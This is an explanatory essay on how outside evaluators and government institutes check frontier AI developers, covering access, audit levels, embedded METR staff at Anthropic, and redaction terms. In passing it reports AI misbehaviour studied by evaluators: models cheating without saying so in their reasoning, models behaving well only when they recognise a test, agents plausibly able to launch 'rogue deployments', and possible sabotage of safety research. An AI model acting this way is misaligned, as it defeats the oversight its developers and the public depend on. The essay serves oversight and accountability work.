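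On 30 November the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which the two directors warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. An institute captured by developers would be unlikely to write this about the developers' main defences. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, while arguing for an agreement on AI among the G20 group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter's broader conclusion, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", was a forecast that the directors called highly uncertain, and it has to be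 judged on different evidence from test results such as the institute's scores on cyber ranges.

### Washington as customer, opponent and examiner

CAISI has weaker protection from politics. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. ABC News reported that two former officials told the Associated Press the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

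Both could turn out to be right. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director can't achieve much without political support. But people outside the government can no longer judge whether that support affects its work, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how models perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Publishing the reports would make a distorted result easier to spot, since other evaluators could try to reproduce it, though it would not prevent political pressure.

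OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that the company accepts some scrutiny, but it is only weak evidence that it wants a demanding examiner, because a developer may prefer a federal body that relies on its cooperation to a regulator with powers of its own.

The rules for federal testing are also secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the framework's text, measures or starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government may have good reasons to conceal individual test questions, since developers could train their models on them. Hiding the general standard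 is harder to justify, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

Other parts of the government have gained influence over releases that CAISI does not have. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Even if approval is not formally required, a developer that declines such a request risks trouble with a government that is also a large customer.

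Anthropic's case shows how serious that trouble can become. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The ruling came one day after the press reported that the White House wanted to test Anthropic's models before the British did.

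The US government has been Anthropic's customer and its opponent in court while also examining its models. None of this shows that CAISI's staff have treated Anthropic unfairly. But if CAISI announced that an Anthropic model was unusually dangerous, readers would have to wonder whether the dispute had influenced the finding. A favourable finding about a company on better terms with the administration would raise the same doubt.

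### Testing a rival country's models

CAISI's best-known evaluation is of Chinese models. In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump directed it to study China's leading models, including whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did.

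When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He and other critics objected that the evaluation's presentation suggested that using the models was a threat, even though the evaluation had found no hidden malicious code in them.

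The criticism applies more to the choice of questions and the presentation than to the measurements. CAISI ran the downloadable models itself and published a long technical report, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of the work. The gap in resistance to jailbreaks is a useful warning to companies planning to build products on DeepSeek models. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards anyway. The test of political narratives was one-sided because CAISI checked for the Chinese government's claims but not the American government's, so it can show that DeepSeek's models repeat propaganda but not that the American models are politically neutral.

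UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models is a partial check from outside the US-China rivalry. It supports CAISI's finding that Chinese models trailed the best American ones at hacking. But UK AISI describes the gap as a shrinking lag of several months, which is more useful for planning than a statement about who dominates. The two institutes tested different models about a year apart, so their figures can't be compared directly.

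Institutes can test open models without the developer's permission. CAISI can therefore test DeepSeek's models whether or not the company likes the results, but it needs the continued cooperation of American companies to test their unreleased models. Politics and access both make it easier for CAISI to criticise Chinese developers than American ones. Its published findings could therefore all be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the industry.

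### Would several institutes be better than one?

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar government institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If several institutes tested the same model, it would be harder for any one government to hide or exaggerate a result.

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They shared findings, but each used its own hacking challenges. On the American set, o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best earlier model solved 35%. On the British set, o1 did no better than the best earlier model. Either result alone would have made readers too sure about whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models. Institutes from several countries also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together that year and found that small differences in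 method could change the scores.

A second institute helps most when its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose each of three institutes has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that none of them gets access to the model before release. The chance that none finds the problem in time rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or about 22%, and adding a fourth institute would barely reduce it.

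The second case resembles the present situation. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so a single request from the White House can end early access for every foreign institute. Several institutes also use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, which makes their results easier to compare but means that a fault in the software could affect them all. Institutes that depend on the same developers for models and advice may also share blind spots.

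Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This is an advantage when it tests Chinese models, or when Washington and Beijing disagree about what a model can do. The advantage is smaller when the model is American and unreleased, because the institute then needs consent from the developer and, judging by events in September, perhaps from the US government.

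The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* warns against relying on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is needed. This warning applies to public institutes as well as companies. Institutes could make their independence easier to judge by publishing a list of the models they asked to test, the date they received each one, and the name of anyone who refused or delayed access. The list would reveal no secrets about the models, and it would have shown the gap in September without a leak to the press.

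## How much must an evaluator be able to see?

A developer that agrees to an evaluation still decides how much to show the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers who offer more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. Any customer can test how well a model writes code, but only people inside a company can see how it supervises the AI agents that work for its own staff.

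### Six kinds of access

The table runs from the least access to the most, though an evaluator sometimes gets one kind without those above it.

| What the evaluator can see | Claims it can check | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What customers can get the model to do, and what it refuses | What the model can do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
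| The model without safeguards | What a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with it | Whether the company has a stronger version or better tools |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model openly planned to cheat or suspected a test | Whether the text reflects how the model really reached its answer |
| Earlier versions | How fast the model's abilities grew, and what training changed | Whether the company has supplied every relevant version |
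| Internal documents and staff | How the company reached its conclusions and how it monitors its models | Whether the documents are complete and the staff frank |
| Nearly everything an employee sees | Whether daily practice matches stated policy | Excluded material, and anything the company hides from its own staff |

Tests alone may not settle a claim about a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, but METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of its ability. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported that judgement.

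Three months later, METR (2026) could also read the reasoning of Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, but it still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can find cheating that isn't visible in its scores, but UK AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

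Evaluators can learn things from earlier versions of a model that they can't learn from the finished one. Suppose a developer catches a model deceiving its users and trains it until the tests no longer detect any deception. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to behave well only when it recognises a test. An evaluator who can compare versions from before and after that training has a better chance of telling which. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR wants developers to help answer questions including whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour.

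A developer's internal documents can change an evaluator's view even when test results do not. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages removed from the public version of its February 2026 report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for a review of that report.

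The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes what METR learned from the private version of the next report, dated August 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The private version gave examples of worrying behaviour and showed how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways in which models might sabotage safety research were more likely.

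The public version also sounded more certain than the private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but readers could not have told from it how close the estimate was to two.

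### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who chooses which documents to read may deserve more trust than one who reads the same number of documents selected by the company. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, indicate how far an audit depends on the company's word.

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
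| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The same for the full range of systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

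They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 partly changes what the auditor examines. An auditor who examines only products will miss some of the risk, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases or have a model stolen.

Only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, because at lower levels a careful liar and an honest company could show the auditor the same evidence. If 1% of a company's incident records contradict its safety claims, an auditor who reads 300 records chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company picks the 300, that chance may be zero. Even a random sample will miss the worst incidents if the company never recorded them.

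To close that gap, an auditor needs evidence that the company could not have arranged. For example, the auditor might measure what all the company's computers are doing and compare the result with the list of models the company reports training. Nobody can yet do this reliably without exposing the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on such methods and try them out early. Until such methods work, even the best audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

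### What four companies showed METR

In early 2026 METR tried a company-wide assessment of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission.

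Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their full written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what confidential information could be made public, and then wrote a joint report.

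METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions a model is able to take, and the main evidence for them comes from testing the model. Motive is whether the model might try to take those actions, and its reasoning and past behaviour are relevant evidence. Opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring, which tests of the model alone cannot measure.

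The evidence about opportunity was uneven. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The report drew on that exercise, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI, but METR did not publish the results until October. METR had to rely more on what the other companies told it about their defences.

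METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. METR could not have reached either conclusion by studying only public products, because the most capable internal models were not necessarily on sale and the defences were inside the companies.

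METR disclosed a serious weakness in the arrangement as a check on the companies. Any participant could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. None of the four did, but readers can't know whether a fifth company began the exercise and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is more useful for judging the industry than for choosing the most careful developer. METR said the companies had nonetheless given it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

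### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this arrangement is meant to let evaluators observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to the people involved, without waiting for a finished model or report.

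On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving this kind of access to a six-person team from METR. It provided them with computers, office space and internal tools, and said their access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. It encouraged employees to talk to the METR members as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

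Anthropic does withhold a few defined kinds of information, including customer data, privileged communications with its lawyers and the architecture (internal design) of its models. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR has to keep their work separate from the rest of its staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation. Evaluators in the middle tier see more, and those in the top tier see nearly what employees see. As of October, only METR was in the top tier, though Anthropic said it eventually wanted several evaluators there. METR may publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in agreed categories, and may state publicly what access it received. That last right matters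 because outsiders can't check for themselves whether an evaluator got the access it was promised.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because the banks know their own risks better than anyone else. The comparison holds for what the examiners see but not for their authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. The company has said all frontier developers should do the same. It also set a target date of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

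It is too early to judge the results. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report five days after the announcement, but it had agreed to that work earlier, under weaker terms and with less access. The work behind its November reports on Anthropic also began before the announcement, in August.

### Five conditions for embedding

In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to accept evaluators on at least these conditions:

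1. The evaluators are independent, control what they write, and disclose and limit conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
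3. The evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or through the loss of their funding.
5. The evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

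The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Many others work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from the policy, although requiring independence also restricts what those organisations may do.

Anthropic's October terms nearly meet the fifth condition, but fall short because the letter makes no exception for a model's architecture. They also failed to meet the second condition while METR was the only evaluator with such access. The signatories described embedding as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for either.

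### Does seeing more prove more?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that an evaluator can see a great deal and still prove little. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise that suits the system and that their results are hard to compare if each uses a different method, EconoTimes reported. Repeating a test may require the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), which developers of closed models don't release.

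METR's work at Anthropic between August and October is a good test of this objection. METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much faster the company was improving its models. Its staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

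Much of that uncertainty had causes other than limited access. The main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. Access to everything the company knew would therefore not have removed all of the uncertainty.

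In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR takes the objection further, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions themselves, as scientists do, and publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they would depend much less on the evaluators' judgement. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which is nearly impossible if each publishes only a verdict.

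Her standard is hard to meet when the evidence is confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the November assessment, so readers got METR's conclusions without it. This is a reason to publish more of what evaluators see rather than show them less. If METR had not seen the private version of the August risk report, it would have had a higher opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

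### Getting too close

People who share an office and need each other's goodwill may come to share an outlook. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre alongside some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably fail the independence rules that bind financial auditors, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave.

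METR's account of its exercise with the four companies supports part of this criticism. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them leave the exercise silently. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice only if an evaluator is equally strict with claims that flatter the company.

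METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. It doubted whether the company's methods would detect a high risk, and it reported weaknesses that a METR employee found in the company's monitoring. But in both of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. These reviews therefore don't show what METR would do if it disagreed with the company on a question that could stop a release.

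Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. It would also help to have several evaluators inside the same company, as proposed in the open letter, since each could notice what another had come to take for granted. The information barrier around METR's team at Anthropic protects secrets, but it may make such assumptions harder to catch, because the colleagues best placed to challenge the team's conclusions can't see the evidence for them.

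### Keeping secrets

Evaluators are also a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and then spent more on security.

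METR limits how much confidential information could be stolen or carelessly revealed. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Embedding evaluators at the company may further reduce the risk of theft if they work on the company's machines, because less material then has to leave the company.

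It does not stop evaluators from remembering what they learned at one company when they work with another. Anthropic said it withheld the architecture of its models because evaluators work with more than one company. It considers architectural details especially damaging if leaked and usually of little relevance to risk, but said it would share them, with explicit internal approval, when they were highly relevant.

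This is a reasonable compromise for most questions. But if a new architecture let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, METR could learn less from the model's written reasoning. METR would be relying on Anthropic to recognise this and tell it.

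## Who decides what the evaluator may publish?

An evaluator that reads a developer's internal documents has usually signed a contract limiting what it may say about them. METR worked under such a contract for the two reports on Anthropic it published on 5 November 2026. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know about the removals because the contract also let METR disclose them.

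### The terms of a report

| Term | What it does | The danger for readers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Stops the evaluator from revealing non-public information anywhere | The evaluator may be unable to correct a misleading claim by the company |
| Review before publication | Lets the company read a draft and point out errors or leaks | The company may press for softer wording or delay the report |
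| Redaction right | Lets the company remove non-public information | Alarming evidence may disappear while reassuring evidence stays |
| Editorial control | Settles who decides the conclusions and wording | If the company has it, the report is no longer independent |
| Right to disclose redactions | Lets the evaluator say that something is missing | Without this right, an incomplete report can look complete |

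Confidentiality also affects what an evaluator's staff can say outside their reports. Under METR's internal policy in February 2026, staff were to base any comments on developers only on public information. They could say that a company's safety policy lacked something METR recommends. Except in official statements, they were to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company had a model close to performing a certain task. The policy also warned them against confirming that METR lacked access to something, because listeners could then work out by elimination what it did have. If a company exaggerates in public, an evaluator whose confidential information contradicts the claim may have to wait until its next report to respond.

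Letting a company review a report before publication is useful because an evaluator can misunderstand a document or accidentally reveal a secret. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on its GPT-5 model before publication. But readers of a reviewed report can't see which sentences changed, or which ones the evaluator softened in advance. If the contract requires the company's approval as well as its comments, the company has a veto.

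METR's joint report on four companies in early 2026 partly addressed this problem. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from none, although a company could still have withdrawn from the exercise without their knowing.

For the November reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, and could say whether a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. The October terms for METR's embedded team limit redactions to agreed categories, but Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of them, EconoTimes reported.

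### What readers can infer from the November reports

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The effect of these restrictions varies by conclusion.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before | A combined index of benchmark scores and several analyses of it | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in training methods |
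| AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration | Remarks by researchers and informal staff polls | Figures for each stage of training |
| Nothing METR observed would prevent further acceleration | Mainly METR's summary | Details of possible bottlenecks |

Readers can test the first conclusion against other published scores. When METR added other developers' models to the index, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders cannot test the analysis of bottlenecks in the same way, because Anthropic redacted it.

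The staff polls are public but weak evidence. On average, employees said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

The redacted evidence apparently did little to change METR's estimate of how fast AI R&D is accelerating, or to make it more precise. METR's overall estimate, which also drew on that evidence, was close to the one from the public index and about as uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that a stronger case lies behind the redactions. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) That may be true of the causes of the acceleration or its likely future, but it is less convincing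 for the speed.

A notice of redaction has limited value if readers don't trust the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator finds five alarming facts and five reassuring ones, all of equal weight, and the company removes four of the alarming ones. Readers see five reassuring facts and one alarming one. They know from the notice that this balance may be wrong, but they can learn the true balance only from the evaluator's own conclusion. The notice would be almost useless if the company could edit that conclusion too.

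Besides redacting findings, a company can prevent an evaluator from reaching them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and safety work. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR disclosed the dropped check, so readers at least know not to treat the report as outside confirmation of how Anthropic divides its computing power.

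### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products but that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

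METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's estimate, just below two, wasn't public, so the contract would have let the company keep it out of METR's review. Anthropic let METR publish the estimate, even though it made the August statement look too confident. This is some evidence that Anthropic used its redaction right to protect secrets rather than to avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can't check the other redactions in the same way.

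METR did not say that the models had definitely crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, though she did not present this as METR's official position. The difference may be partly due to timing, because the review judged the July models while her colleagues' report described the company in October. The measurements are also so uncertain that it is hard to tell whether a factor close to two is above or below a threshold of two.

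The correction also came late. METR's review appeared almost twelve weeks after Benzinga's story, and in the meantime the public had only Anthropic's wording.

### Can an evaluator publish bad news under these terms?

A company that can redact evidence doesn't necessarily suppress criticism. In May, METR (2026) had already published a harsher verdict on Anthropic's previous report, concluding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

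The Anthropic report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the survey. METR's task did not include judging whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, and METR said in its updated review that it had not considered the question.

METR has been better able to judge a company's report when it could compare the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic supplied drafts of both for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could check whether the public version gave a fair impression of the private one. METR still warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

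A company could also change its report after the evaluator has approved it. METR (2026) guarded against this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March, and explained how the reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to publish something close to the March version, and promised an updated review if any changes materially affected its opinions.

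### The case for redaction

A report that explains exactly how a company's monitoring fails could show an intruder how to get past it. Anthropic also argues that some information, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. The company says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf.

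Another argument for redaction is safety. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same ground. If AI research is already accelerating dangerously, publishing ways to speed it up would make matters worse. Even a single figure could help a rival by showing that a certain approach is worth trying.

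This argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic. The details that could make AI more dangerous in a rival's hands are often the same ones that keep Anthropic ahead of that rival. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or to protect its lead, and Anthropic's staff may not always be able to tell either.

A company might show evaluators much less if it had no right to redact their reports. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and forecasts for a future model, and few companies would share these if an evaluator could publish them at will. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

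### The case against redaction

Redaction can also keep useful safety work from rivals. Cotra says companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents, because sharing detailed information privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. People have tried it, she says, and found it very hard. The published documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works.

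She also wants evidence to reach scientists outside the industry, because they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do. Without the evidence, they can't contribute much to arguments about how much risk is acceptable.

Cotra doesn't expect evaluators to publish everything. She gives METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example of what is possible. METR withheld its prompts and code but explained its methods in an appendix, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November reports fall well short of that standard. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement more than it would have liked.

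### Narrower and shorter redactions

One remedy is to limit redactions to an agreed list of categories. This is better than letting the developer remove anything non-public, but a category such as "commercially sensitive" can cover almost any fact about a company. A contract could name a third person to settle disputes, much as judges sometimes read disputed documents privately before deciding whether a party may withhold them. That person would need technical knowledge and no stake in either side, and may be hard to find in so small a field.

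The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes a deadline for requesting redactions, which would stop a company from delaying an unwelcome report indefinitely. The redactions themselves could also expire. Technical secrets lose their value as rivals catch up, so much of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 may be harmless to publish in a year or two.

Readers would then need to know that nobody had altered the hidden text in the meantime. METR could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its unredacted report on the day it releases the public version. Anthropic has published hashes for some unrepaired software flaws. When the redactions expired, anyone could check the full text against METR's hash to confirm that it was the original.

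### Showing the full report to someone

People with a duty of confidentiality could read the evaluator's full report immediately. Protecting trade secrets is no reason to withhold it from the company's board, which is responsible for the company and can already see its secrets. A board that reads only management's summary may miss the evidence that worried the evaluator most.

Regulators are another possibility, and the EU AI Office can already demand documents. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for evidence. PulseAugur's summary of a METR note on disclosure lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information that companies can't publish.

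The same note acknowledges that competitors might obtain the information through a leak, and that developers might avoid looking for risks they would then have to report. Requiring developers to carry out certain tests would reduce the second problem. Neither arrangement lets the public check the evidence, but under both, someone besides the company and its chosen evaluator has seen it.

### Protection from retaliation

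An evaluator may have the right to criticise a company but be afraid to do so. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Without suing an evaluator or breaking a contract, a company can punish it by choosing a different one next time and giving an innocent reason that would be hard to disprove.

For this reason, a company's promise not to retaliate is easier to enforce when the retaliation is a lawsuit than when it is the loss of future work. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would protect the evaluator better. But it would also make an incompetent evaluator harder to replace, so it would need an exception for poor work, and someone other than the company would have to decide when the exception applied.

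Researchers who study public products without a contract need no permission to publish, but the company may close their accounts, take them to court or claim that their tests broke its terms of use. A safe harbour is a law or a company's promise that protects people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It can cover both legal action and the loss of an account.

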